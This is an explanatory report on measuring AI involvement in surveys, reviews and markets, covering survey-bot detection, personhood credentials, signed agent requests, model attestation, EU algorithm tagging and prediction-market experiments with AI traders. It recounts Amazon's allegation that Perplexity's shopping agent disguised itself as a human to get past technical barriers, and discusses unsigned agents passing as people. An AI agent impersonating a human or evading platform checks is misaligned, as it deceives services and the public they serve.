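AI agents may be able to pass as people, but that doesn't mean many are trying to. In April 2026, a team led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, reported that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers contained text that a human probably hadn't written, according to Retraction Watch. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400. Prolific's own detection tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI, 25 from each of five systems, and all 124 completed by people.

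Westwood declined the team's invitation to collaborate. He pointed out that Prolific, which funded the study, has a financial stake in the result, and that nobody can verify the claims because the company hasn't given outside researchers access to the tool. Both objections are fair, and the second is more serious. A company with a stake in the result can still be right, but other researchers need to be able to test its tool on people and agents they choose.

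As with the small tests of style detectors, a perfect score on 124 people doesn't rule out false positives. A tool that wrongly flags 2.4% of people would still flag none of the 124 about 5% of the time (0.976¹²⁴ ≈ 0.05). Even a tool that wrongly flags 1% would flag about 48 of 4,800 people if no agents took part. So a finding that less than 1% of participants were agents is consistent with there being none.

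By the same reasoning, though, the tool's sensitivity is probably at least 97.6% for systems like the five it was tested on. So if it flagged fewer than 1% of responses, such systems can't have supplied much more than 1%. The tool could have missed other kinds of agents.

False positives can't explain the Mechanical Turk result, since a rate of 2.4% would account for only about 10 of the 64 or so flagged responses. But most of those responses may not have come from AI either. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that Gordon's team ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. The team concluded that the responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots, so the evidence again supports calling them automated better than it supports calling them AI-generated.

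The independent figures in the table above partly agree with Prolific's. The 6% failure rate on Prolific isn't statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% among people tested in person. The 19.6% on the Qualtrics panel is harder to reconcile with fewer than 1% across 12 suppliers. Some of the difference probably comes from who took part and what counted as a failure. Gordon's team used participants with high approval ratings, while the independent tests may also have flagged people who looked up or pasted answers.

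The independent study also checked whether the flagged responses affected its results. It asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. The filter therefore removed responses that were distorting the survey. Those responses might have come from agents, but people who use AI for surveys would presumably also rate the practice as more acceptable.

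### What this costs respondents

The data that expose a program can also identify a person. Typing rhythm varies between people, and a network address combined with details of a device can link someone's answers across surveys. A full keystroke log also includes anything a respondent typed and then deleted, such as the name of an illness. A collector can reduce this risk by storing only the intervals between keystrokes.

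The people tested in person gave written consent for the research, but someone who answers a government consultation may not expect the department to record how they type. A promise of anonymity also means less if the server keeps network addresses.

Deleting the data quickly would protect respondents but destroy the evidence that a flag was correct. In the vaping consultation, the department withheld the metadata, so outsiders couldn't check its work. An independent auditor with confidential access could examine such records without exposing respondents or revealing the tests to people who want to evade them.

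Some people are also more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Those who use screen readers, dictate their answers or hide their network address for privacy look more like programs than the average respondent does. Westwood warns that harder test questions could filter out less educated people and non-native speakers. Discussing the vaping case, Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

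### Which model, and for whom

Behaviour reveals little about which model produced an answer. Westwood's AI respondent can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or on open-weight models, and the same software enters the answers in every case. A collector might learn to recognise that software by its clicks, but they wouldn't identify the model.

Behaviour is better evidence that many contributions share an operator than of which model produced them, and the shared operator may matter more. If 400 survey accounts use one device and finish in the same rhythm, a pollster can treat them as a single source without knowing what software ran them. Doing so avoids most of the loss in effective sample size that 400 correlated answers would cause.

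The operator may still be working for someone else. A network address might lead to a company that rents out servers, and from there to a marketing firm, without revealing who paid the firm. In the vaping case, Maani and Gilmore couldn't attribute the responses to anyone, but wrote that their scale and consistency suggested a coordinated campaign, in keeping with the tobacco industry's past efforts to manipulate consultations.

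The consultation's data give some reason to be cautious about that suspicion. The form required respondents to state any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 declared one. Of those who answered the question on disposable vapes, 64% supported restrictions. But people who admit such links may not be typical of the industry, and the department didn't ask directly about links to the vaping industry.

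## Identity attestation for people, agents and models

Shared devices and typing rhythms may show that 400 survey accounts belong together, but they seldom show who controls them. A collector can also ask contributors for an *identity attestation*, a statement by a trusted issuer about who or what is taking part, with a digital signature that others can check. An issuer might vouch that a reviewer is a real person, that a certain company runs an agent, or that a certain model produced a text. Proving one of these claims provides little evidence for the other two.

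### Proving that a contributor is a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. A shop could ask reviewers for this instead of a passport, which many people would refuse to show and which would reveal names the shop doesn't need. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym at every service. Services can't link the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records with the issuer. The scheme relies on the fact that AI can't pass as a person offline, when the issuer checks applicants, or break the cryptography afterwards.

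Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, sketch the mathematics for the EU's planned digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents. For the shop that sells the kettle, it would work roughly like this:

1. *Issue.* An authority checks who the applicant is and signs a credential. The credential contains a secret number, the seed, in a sealed form that the authority can't read. The authority accepts only one seed per person.
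2. *Presentation.* When the person opens an account, the app computes a pseudonym from the seed, the shop's web address and an index number. It also produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the pseudonym comes from the seed in a valid credential and reveals nothing else.
3. *Check.* The shop verifies the proof and looks for an existing account with that pseudonym. The same person, shop and index always give the same result.
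4. *Revocation.* The shop can ban the pseudonym. The authority can withdraw the credential, which prevents new proofs. But it can't tell the shop which reviews a thief posted with a stolen credential, because it can't connect the credential to the pseudonym.

The pseudonym is F(*seed*; *address*, *index*), where F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. Mayrhofer and colleagues define unlinkability with a guessing game. A service picks two people, and a coin toss decides which of them registers a new pseudonym. The service may look at all their other pseudonyms before it guesses who registered. The scheme is unlinkable if the service is right barely more than half the time.

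The shop can limit how many accounts one person has by restricting which indexes it accepts. If it accepts only index 1, each credential can open only one account. But a cap is optional in this design, which aims to let people hold several pseudonyms at the same service, for example to separate family purchases from business orders. Without a cap, one person could have written all 1,000 of the kettle's reviews under 1,000 valid pseudonyms, whereas a cap of three would mean that at least 334 people wrote them. The claim "All our reviewers are verified people" therefore means almost nothing unless the shop also states the cap.

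### World ID and the EU wallet

The best-known working system is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. World scans people's irises with a device called an Orb and has offered them cryptocurrency for taking part. Eightco (2026), an investor in World, reported that World had more than 39 million members in July and that an Orb had verified more than 18 million of them. The rest haven't passed the check that establishes uniqueness. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app offers three types of proof and that "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb.

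Companies that use World ID choose which level of verification to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A collector that relies on World ID should therefore state that level as well as the cap. World ID also covers only 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, which is a problem for anything meant to represent the public.

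Data protection regulators have objected to the way World collects and keeps biometric data. The Bavaria Data Protection Authority (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes (numerical summaries of iris scans) as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. When it announced the decision, the Bavaria Data Protection Authority (2024) also required a proper deletion procedure and explicit consent for some steps, and said the company planned to appeal. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) reports that Thailand's regulator objected to both the scans and the payments for them, blocked the scans, and ordered the deletion of 1.2 million of them.

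Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Orb, responded to a similar order in the Philippines by saying that its system "does not identify individuals" and doesn't store biometric data, according to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*. Even if that is true, deletion is hard to reconcile with limiting each person to one credential, because an issuer that erases every trace of a former member can't recognise that person when they enrol again.

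The EU wallet would start from government identity documents instead of irises. Few Europeans could use one to sign a review today. Every member state was supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted only three that had done so by mid-September. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official says practically no country will meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements in December.

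It is also unclear how much anonymity the finished wallet will offer. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) wants a separate pseudonym for each service, and its *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* warns that services and issuers could combine what they know to identify someone. The digital rights group epicenter.works followed the vote on the technical rules in June 2026. Its account, *The Law Cannot Fix What Technology Has Broken* (2026), lists one clear win, which is registration certificates that help stop services from asking for too much data. The group says it lost on pseudonyms and protection against tracking. Governments must also put a portrait in the wallet, although they can let citizens opt out. The group advises against using the wallet until independent auditors have examined it.

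These objections matter for reviews and comments because pseudonymity distinguishes a personhood credential from an ordinary identity check. If a service can insist on a name or a portrait, contributors can still use the wallet to prove that they are people, but they lose the pseudonymity that personhood credentials were meant to protect.

### Proving who runs an agent

A browser sends each website a line of text naming itself, but anyone can change that line, so an agent can present itself as an ordinary copy of Chrome. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a signature that is much harder to fake. Meunier works at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and Major at Google.

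The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its website. The agent signs its requests with the private key and adds a header that points to the directory. The shop's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. If someone steals the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from the directory, and servers that fetch the updated directory will reject the thief's requests.

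The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) isn't yet a finished standard; the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to its document history. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an operator states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it.

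A valid signature shows which company controls the key. If all that company's customers share the key, a shop that receives 400 signed reviews can't tell whether they came from 400 customers or one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for single *instances* of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information about it.

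*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) covers a range of such identifiers. The simplest shows only that some agent took part, while a unique identifier can link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. The paper also suggests publishing summary statistics based on identifiers to show how much agents operate in high-risk settings. A shop that published similar statistics about its reviews, broken down by operator, would be making a composition disclosure.

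An identifier still doesn't show that anyone asked the agent to post. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, address this by building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind most "sign in with" buttons. Suppose a customer wants an agent to review the kettle:

1. The customer signs in with an identity provider and authorises the agent to post one review within a week.
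2. The provider signs a token that links the customer, the agent and that permission.
3. The agent presents the token to the shop, which checks the signature, the permission and the expiry date.
4. If the customer changes their mind, the provider cancels the token.

Delegation gets more complicated when one agent hands part of a task to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys ways to handle this. Cryptography can prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. When several people share an agent, one scheme lets it keep its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. That is sensible for office software, but if the agent posted a review, a shop would want to know which person it was acting for.

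Payment companies have taken attestation further than anyone has for reviews. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of one transaction. A customer could likewise sign the final text of a review, so that changing a single word would invalidate the approval. The shop would know that the customer had approved those exact words, but not whether they had read them.

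### Amazon v. Perplexity

Agents can use these schemes, but the schemes don't require them to. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep out the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on a user's behalf. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts Amazon's allegation that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that threatened Amazon's advertising.

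In March 2026 a judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under federal and Californian computer crime laws. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that stays during the appeal kept the injunction from ever taking effect. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. Amazon asked again, and on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

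The outcome depended on how Perplexity's Comet browser works. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the browser runs on the user's own computer. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, and those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the agent is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon's computers.

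This doesn't give agents a right to pass as people. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. So Amazon could presumably make customers agree that their agents will identify themselves, and pursue those who break the agreement. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could face legal trouble for breaking terms they never looked up.

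Signed requests are also harder to use when an agent sends them from the user's own browser, as Comet does. An operator that runs its agent on its own servers can keep the private key there. Perplexity would have to either put a key on every customer's computer, where someone might copy it, or sign each request remotely.

### Proving which model produced a text

An operator may name the wrong model, sometimes without knowing it. Some processors can provide evidence of which model was used by running software in a protected area of memory and signing a statement about what they have loaded. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. When the chip loads a model, it computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the model does. The protected software then signs each text the model produces together with that hash. Anyone who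 receives the text can check the signature and compare the hash with one the model's developer has published. If researchers find a flaw in a chip, the manufacturer can withdraw the chip's certificate.

The developer has to publish the hash but can keep the model secret. The method would suit a pollster who publishes simulated respondents and wants to prove which model produced them. It suits reviews less well, because correcting one typo invalidates the signature, and a contributor who wants to look human can leave the signature off. The signed statement also doesn't show whether the text came from a customer's honest notes or from the instruction "write five stars", unless it covers the prompt too.

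A customer can test from outside, without special hardware, whether a service is running the model it claims to. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts many times each to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers. Gao and colleagues also released a million model outputs for developing such tests, including outputs from compressed and watermarked versions of the same models.

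Suppose the trusted copy begins its answer to some prompt with "Sure" 70% of the time and the service does so 50% of the time. With 100 answers from each, the gap of 20 points is about three standard errors, which is good evidence of a difference. With 10 answers from each, the same gap is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. A shop with a single review cannot use this method, but the company that runs the agent could.

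Such a company has some reason to check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The researchers applied Gao's test to three of them, with eight model configurations and four sets of test questions. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both differed from OpenAI's originals on mathematics and science questions, and a separate fingerprinting method supported this finding.

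At the paper's 5% threshold, a faithful service would fail about one test in 20 by chance, so a single failure would mean little. The agreement between methods is more persuasive. A failed test doesn't identify what the service is running, which could be a different model or a compressed version of the right one. The paper also warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because the test covers only the sampled answers. An agent company that buys from such a reseller could declare "GPT-5" in good faith and be wrong.

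### 500 verified people and their agents

Now suppose that 500 people with personhood credentials, capped at one account each, let an agent write their review of the kettle. This is now plausible. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes AgentKit, which lets people who have verified themselves with World delegate their identity to an agent. Assume that one company runs all 500 agents, and that each agent signs its requests and carries a delegation token. Hardware attestation of the text is optional.

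| Disclosable fact | Personhood credential | Signed request and delegation token | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was involved | Open | Established for submitting the review | Established for writing it |
| How much of the work AI did | Open | Open | Partly: the model produced the final wording |
| Which model it was | Open | Only the operator's word | Established |
| Who operated it | Open | Established: the company | Open |
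| Whose view the review carries | Open | Open: a customer authorised the agent | Open |

The personhood column looks empty because that credential shows only how many people wrote the reviews. This is useful because it rules out a bot farm with 500 invented customers. But none of the columns shows whether the 500 people had an opinion of the kettle, or even owned one. The shop would need its purchase records to check that.

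The shop can also infer almost nothing about the effective sample size from the credentials, because it would see 500 valid ones however much each customer contributed to their review. If each customer told the agent what they thought, the reviews could be worth up to 500 independent opinions. If they all said only "review my kettle" and the same model made up the rest, the reviews would be worth about two, at the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier.

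A simple improvement would be for the shop to have customers choose the star rating themselves and let the agent write only the text. The shop could also ask customers to approve the final version, as in the payment protocols. Customers could still tap five stars without thinking, as they could before AI agents existed.

### Rented credentials and excluded people

The kettle's manufacturer might pay 500 people to let its agent post in their names, and every credential would be genuine. Adler and colleagues argue that a bad actor would find it difficult to obtain many credentials, but renting one may be much easier than obtaining it. The wallet design makes a credential hard to hand over by keeping its key on the phone and requiring a fingerprint or face check. A delegation tool removes much of that difficulty, because the owner can authorise someone else's agent in a few taps.

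An attacker has to pay for each rented person, who can provide only one account per service. At an invented price of $5 per person, 500 reviews would cost $2,500, when extra accounts might otherwise be nearly free. That would deter someone who wants 100,000 fake comments, but it wouldn't protect a close poll. In the earlier example, 41 extra "no" answers reversed a majority among 1,000 people. Those answers would cost $205 if the poll was open to anyone with a credential.

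Other people can't get a credential because they lack identity documents, a suitable phone or an Orb nearby. Leaving them out can distort a total as much as AI does. If 10% of the public has no credential and supports a proposal at 70%, while everyone else supports it at 50%, true support is 52% but a poll of credential holders shows 50%. Adler and colleagues recommend letting people choose among several issuers, which could rely on government documents, biometrics or people vouching for one another. This would let more people get a credential but weaken the limit on accounts per person. If a shop accepts four issuers, one person may hold four accounts, so 1,000 reviews could come from as few as 250 people. A collector could instead accept contributions without credentials and publish the totals with and without those contributions.

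### Anonymity and the power of issuers

Unlinkable pseudonyms are a good but incomplete answer to the fear that credentials will end anonymity. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that if a person's seed leaks, others may be able to link that person's pseudonyms, including old ones. One of their two suggested constructions would also become linkable if someone built an efficient quantum computer. The cryptography protects only the credential, and Desai and colleagues found that a frontier model can often name the author of an anonymous review from the writing alone. In the United States, constitutional protection of anonymous speech may also limit what public agencies can demand.

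An issuer can exclude someone by refusing them a credential. Once it has issued one, the wallet design should prevent it from seeing where the holder uses their pseudonyms, blocking them from creating new ones or impersonating them. But the cryptography doesn't stop a dishonest issuer from creating credentials for people who don't exist. A government that wanted to swamp a consultation could issue itself 10,000 credentials, and unlinkability would make the fraud harder to trace. Publishing results by issuer would help outsiders notice if responses from one issuer's credentials differed greatly from the rest, though independent audits of enrolment would be better evidence.

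Agent identifiers raise a similar concern. If large websites admit only agents from a short list of companies, those websites decide who can build an agent, and the list may exclude a small developer or someone running an open-weight model at home.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

An agent that runs in a customer's browser without a signature looks much like the customer to the server. This is the main weakness of using agent identifiers to count AI contributions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a service that deals only with agents could refuse any without an identifier, but that this is harder for services that also have other visitors. An exchange can require identifiers for trading algorithms, and a comment portal could issue verified keys to organisations that submit in bulk, but a shop's review form has to stay open to people, who have no agent identifier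 to show.

The shop could require every contributor to present either a personhood credential or an agent identifier. Undeclared agents would still get in, but only with a real person's credential, so the cap would limit how many accounts they could use. The number of signed reviews would still be a minimum for AI involvement, as with watermarks.

The accuracy of the count would depend a lot on how the shop treated signed reviews. If they had less weight in the star rating, customers and agent companies would have a strong reason to leave the signature off. A shop that mainly wants an accurate count might do better to give signed reviews the same weight as others at first and let identified agents skip the CAPTCHA.

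## Tagging automated orders in financial and prediction markets

For years, securities regulators have required trading firms to identify their algorithms. When a firm in the EU trades shares for itself, the record of the trade identifies the person or program that decided on it and the one that placed the order. These records go to supervisors, who use them to look for market abuse, but the public can't see them.

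### One order under the EU's rules

The duty comes from MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, and its companion regulation, MiFIR. Take an investment firm that trades with its own money, and whose software decides to buy 10,000 shares in the kettle's manufacturer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls this an investment decision algorithm, because it chooses what to buy or sell. A second program, an order execution algorithm, generates the orders and sends them to the exchange. The records then build up as follows:

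1. *The firm names its algorithms.* Delegated Regulation 2017/590, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), requires a separate code for each set of software or trading strategy. The firm chooses the code, must use it consistently, and can't give it to a different algorithm later.
2. *The exchange records the order.* The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) lists what it must keep. This includes the firm's identity, both algorithm codes, the client if there is one, and the time of every change, cancellation and execution.
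3. *The firm reports the trade.* It names both algorithms in a report to its national regulator by the close of the next working day. That regulator can pass the report to others.
4. *Both keep the order records for five years.* According to the European Commission (2016), firms don't have to report orders as they do trades, so a regulator that wants to see an order that never led to a trade has to ask for it.

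With these records, a supervisor can replay the exchange's order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell) event by event. Every event has a sequence number, and every order has a record of its priority in the queue. If the kettle maker's share price jumped for a minute, the supervisor could check whether one algorithm had placed many buy orders, sold shares at the higher price and then cancelled the buy orders. Client codes can also reveal when one client trades through several firms.

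The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2016), a draft of Regulation 2017/590, justifies naming algorithms as well as people on the grounds that either "may be responsible for market abuse". In practice, the firm is responsible for its software. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, stresses that a firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance when it uses another company's algorithm.

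### What the codes leave out

A firm has to name whoever made the investment decision only if it traded for itself or under a discretionary mandate, where a client lets the firm choose investments. If a customer's own AI agent picks the shares and sends the order through an ordinary broker, the decision field stays blank, because nobody at the broker made the decision. The record still identifies the customer and whoever handled the execution. Such orders could soon be common. Galanis (2026) notes in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* that the US retail broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts.

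Order records can also omit AI advice. ESMA doesn't count software that only tells a trader about an opportunity as algorithmic trading, provided the execution isn't algorithmic. A trader who asks a chatbot what to buy and enters the order by hand will therefore appear as the human decision-maker. But if a program sets the price, quantity or timing, ESMA treats the order as algorithmic even if a person has to read and approve it. This cutoff is strict, and it is clearer than what most collectors of reviews or survey answers have.

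When a person and a program both work on executing an order, the firm names whichever had primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. The record then contains only that name and doesn't show how they divided the work.

The codes also don't identify the underlying model, or even show whether the algorithm uses AI. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor its detailed rules on algorithmic trading specifically address AI, so a language model gets the same kind of code as a ten-line rule. ESMA also considers professional trading without algorithms an exception now, so the algorithmic share would probably be close to 100% and reveal almost nothing about language models.

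Each firm makes up its own codes, so a supervisor can't use them to find out whether many firms rely on the same model. If 40 firms ran their trading on one language model, the supervisor would see at least 40 unrelated codes, even though the firms would tend to make the same mistakes.

The supervisor could still ask the firms, which have to record every material change to an algorithm. ESMA's examples of changes that may call for new tests include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. Asking firms would work for an investigation into one of them, but it would be a slow way to discover that half the market had switched to the same model.

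A field for the model's name would be more useful, and the EU has an opportunity to add one. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) proposed no changes to the reporting and record-keeping rules because ESMA wanted a broader review first. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) then recommended a single system in which firms would report each transaction once. ESMA hasn't yet considered which data fields the system should contain. But the reform is mainly meant to reduce costs, so adding a field would need a strong justification. Firms might also unknowingly enter the wrong model, as the tests of unofficial model resellers suggest.

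### Germany, India and the United States

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 introduced a similar duty. From 2014, almost four years before MiFID II took effect, traders had to mark orders that an algorithm had generated and identify the algorithm. The German flag applied only to automated orders, so a missing flag could mean either that a person placed the order or that the firm forgot to add it. The EU's records name a person or an algorithm, which makes most omissions easier to notice.

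India's scheme covers members of the public, so it is closer to the problem that shops and pollsters face. In February 2025 the country's securities regulator, SEBI, published rules for retail investors who trade through software connected to their broker. Every automated order must carry an identifier issued by the exchange. Under the exchanges' standards, people who write their own trading programs must register any that send more than ten orders a second. Slower programs share a generic identifier, which shows that an order is automated but not which program sent it.

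An AI agent that makes a few trades a day would fall well below that threshold. The generic identifier would still let an exchange calculate what share of retail orders came from software, which most review sites can't do for their reviews, but it wouldn't separate language models from simple scripts. SEBI distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and replicate, from "black box" ones, whose sellers must register as research analysts. A product built on a language model would presumably be a black box. SEBI postponed the scheme's original August 2025 start, then set 1 April 2026 as the date it would apply to all brokers.

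In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, proposed going much further in 2015. Its Regulation AT would have required more automated traders to register, test their systems and adopt prescribed risk controls. They would also have had to store their source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena.

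Trading firms objected most strongly to the source code rule. Their code was a trade secret, and they feared it would leak or that hackers would steal it from the government. Critics inside the CFTC thought the agency should need a subpoena to get the code. A revised version in 2016 required a vote of the commissioners before staff could demand it, which didn't satisfy the critics. Others considered the whole proposal too expensive and too prescriptive. The CFTC withdrew it in June 2020 and instead proposed broad principles for exchanges.

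The main objection to Regulation AT, that it would give regulators access to firms' source code, doesn't apply to a tag. A European firm can report that "ALGO-0417" bought shares without revealing how the algorithm works. Naming the underlying model would reveal a little more, but still far less than the source code would.

### Why tagging works on exchanges

An exchange accepts orders only from its members and the clients they vouch for, and every order passes through its systems. Regulators can fine members, and most members need a licence, which they could lose. An online shop has none of this power over its reviewers. It can usually only close an account, and a bot farm can open another.

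Confidentiality helps too, because only the exchange and the regulators see the codes. A firm would have good reason to resist tagging if its rivals could follow each of its algorithms through the market. Confidentiality would also help with reviews, since honest reviewers may be more willing to tell a shop that they used AI if the shop publishes only the total number who did.

Even with these advantages, the data can be wrong for years. In 2019 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined UBS £27.6 million for 135.8 million errors in its transaction reports, made over nine and a half years. Those errors weren't specifically about algorithm codes, but they show that a legal duty and the threat of fines don't guarantee accurate records, even at a large bank.

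Confidential tags also don't help someone who sees only the price. That may not matter much for shares, since few people read a share price as a poll, but it matters more for prediction markets.

### Who trades in prediction markets

When a prediction market contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 62 cents, journalists often report a 62% chance as the market's forecast. These prices can be good forecasts. Galanis cites a study in which prices on the US exchange Kalshi predicted inflation and economic growth figures at least as accurately as professional forecasters did.

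Kalshi and its main competitor, Polymarket, both let customers trade through software. There is still no good estimate of the share of trading that comes from AI agents, partly because "bot" and "AI agent" are different categories. Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so anyone can see when a wallet (the blockchain equivalent of an account) trades every few seconds all night, but either a simple script or a language model could produce that pattern. One operator can also run hundreds of wallets, and an agent that trades twice a week looks much like a person.

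The public data are better for detecting some kinds of manipulation, such as *wash trading*, in which someone effectively trades with themselves. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), by Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi of Columbia University, describes a method that identifies wallets that open and close positions quickly, then checks whether they trade mostly with others that do the same. Genuine fast traders also close positions quickly, but they usually trade with all sorts of people.

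Researchers estimate that wash trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years. The share approached 60% in one week of December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at around 20% in October 2025. The researchers couldn't confirm who owned the wallets, so these are estimates of suspicious trading. The researchers suggest that some traders hoped to qualify for a future cryptocurrency handout by looking active. Much of this trading was probably automated, but the study doesn't measure automation or the use of AI.

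Wash trading inflates volume more than it moves prices, because the same person is on both sides. But readers often treat high volume as a sign that a price reflects many people's views. If a quarter of a market's $100 million in trades were wash trades, only $75 million would come from people trading with one another, and that figure wouldn't show how many people traded.

US law prohibits wash trading on CFTC-regulated exchanges, including Kalshi. Those exchanges must monitor trading and keep an audit trail. The principles the CFTC adopted after withdrawing Regulation AT also require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading, whether a person or a program sends the orders. None of these rules requires an exchange to publish how much of its trading is automated.

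Kalshi verifies its customers' identities and could probably publish the share of volume that arrives through its software interface and the number of separate customers behind it. This would be a useful composition disclosure, although it would miss agents that trade through the ordinary website. Polymarket's international exchange would have more trouble counting customers because it has let people trade with just a crypto wallet.

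The number of AI traders may matter less than which traders have good information. Galanis cites research on real prediction markets that found informed traders were a small minority, but markets that included them gave better forecasts. A few traders can also distort prices for weeks. In another study he cites, researchers deliberately shifted prices in 817 markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later.

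### Can AI traders combine what they know?

A prediction market is supposed to combine information that different people hold. Galanis tested whether AI agents can do this without humans. In each simulated market, three agents took turns trading contracts on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The outcome depended on three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country had passed 1 million. Each fact had a 50% chance of being true, and no agent knew all three.

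An automated market maker set the price and adjusted it after each trade. Under its formula, an agent maximises its expected profit from a single trade by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability. The other agents can then infer what that agent knew from the price.

In the easiest version, the answer is yes if at least two of three facts are true, and each agent knows one fact. All three are true. The first agent knows that its fact is true, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the others is too, and it should move the price to 0.75. The second agent can infer that the first fact is true, because the price would otherwise be 0.25. It knows its own fact is also true, so it should move the price to 1.

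The medium and hard versions require all three facts to be true. In the medium version, the last agent knows its own fact is false, so it doesn't need to use the price. In the hard version, all three facts are true, so the last agent has to work out what the other two knew.

The hardest version is an old logic puzzle in disguise. The answer is yes only if exactly two facts are true, and each agent knows the two facts that don't bear its own number. Again, all three are true, so the correct price is 0:

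1. Agent 1 sees that facts 2 and 3 are true. The answer depends on fact 1, so it sets the price at 0.5. If facts 2 and 3 had both been false, it would have set the price at 0, so the others now know that at least one of them is true.
2. Agent 2 sees that facts 1 and 3 are true and leaves the price at 0.5. If fact 3 had been false, it could have worked out that fact 2 was true, and it would have moved the price to 0 or 1.
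3. Agent 3 sees that facts 1 and 2 are true. From the fact that agent 2 did nothing, it can conclude that fact 3 is also true. That makes three, so it should move the price to 0.

In theory, fully rational traders would reach the right price in all four versions. The January 2026 experiment included 1,772 markets with 12 teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the two easier versions, the median market probability of the correct outcome was nearly 1. It fell to 0.73 in the hard version and to 0.5, equal to chance, in the hardest.

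In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the correct one:

| Version | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the April models made a different kind of mistake. 10.4% of their markets were confidently wrong (within 0.1 of the wrong answer), compared with 30.3% for all the January teams, but 66.0% ended close to 0.5, up from 37.6%. A bettor would prefer the newer models' errors, but someone using the price as a forecast would learn little from either group.

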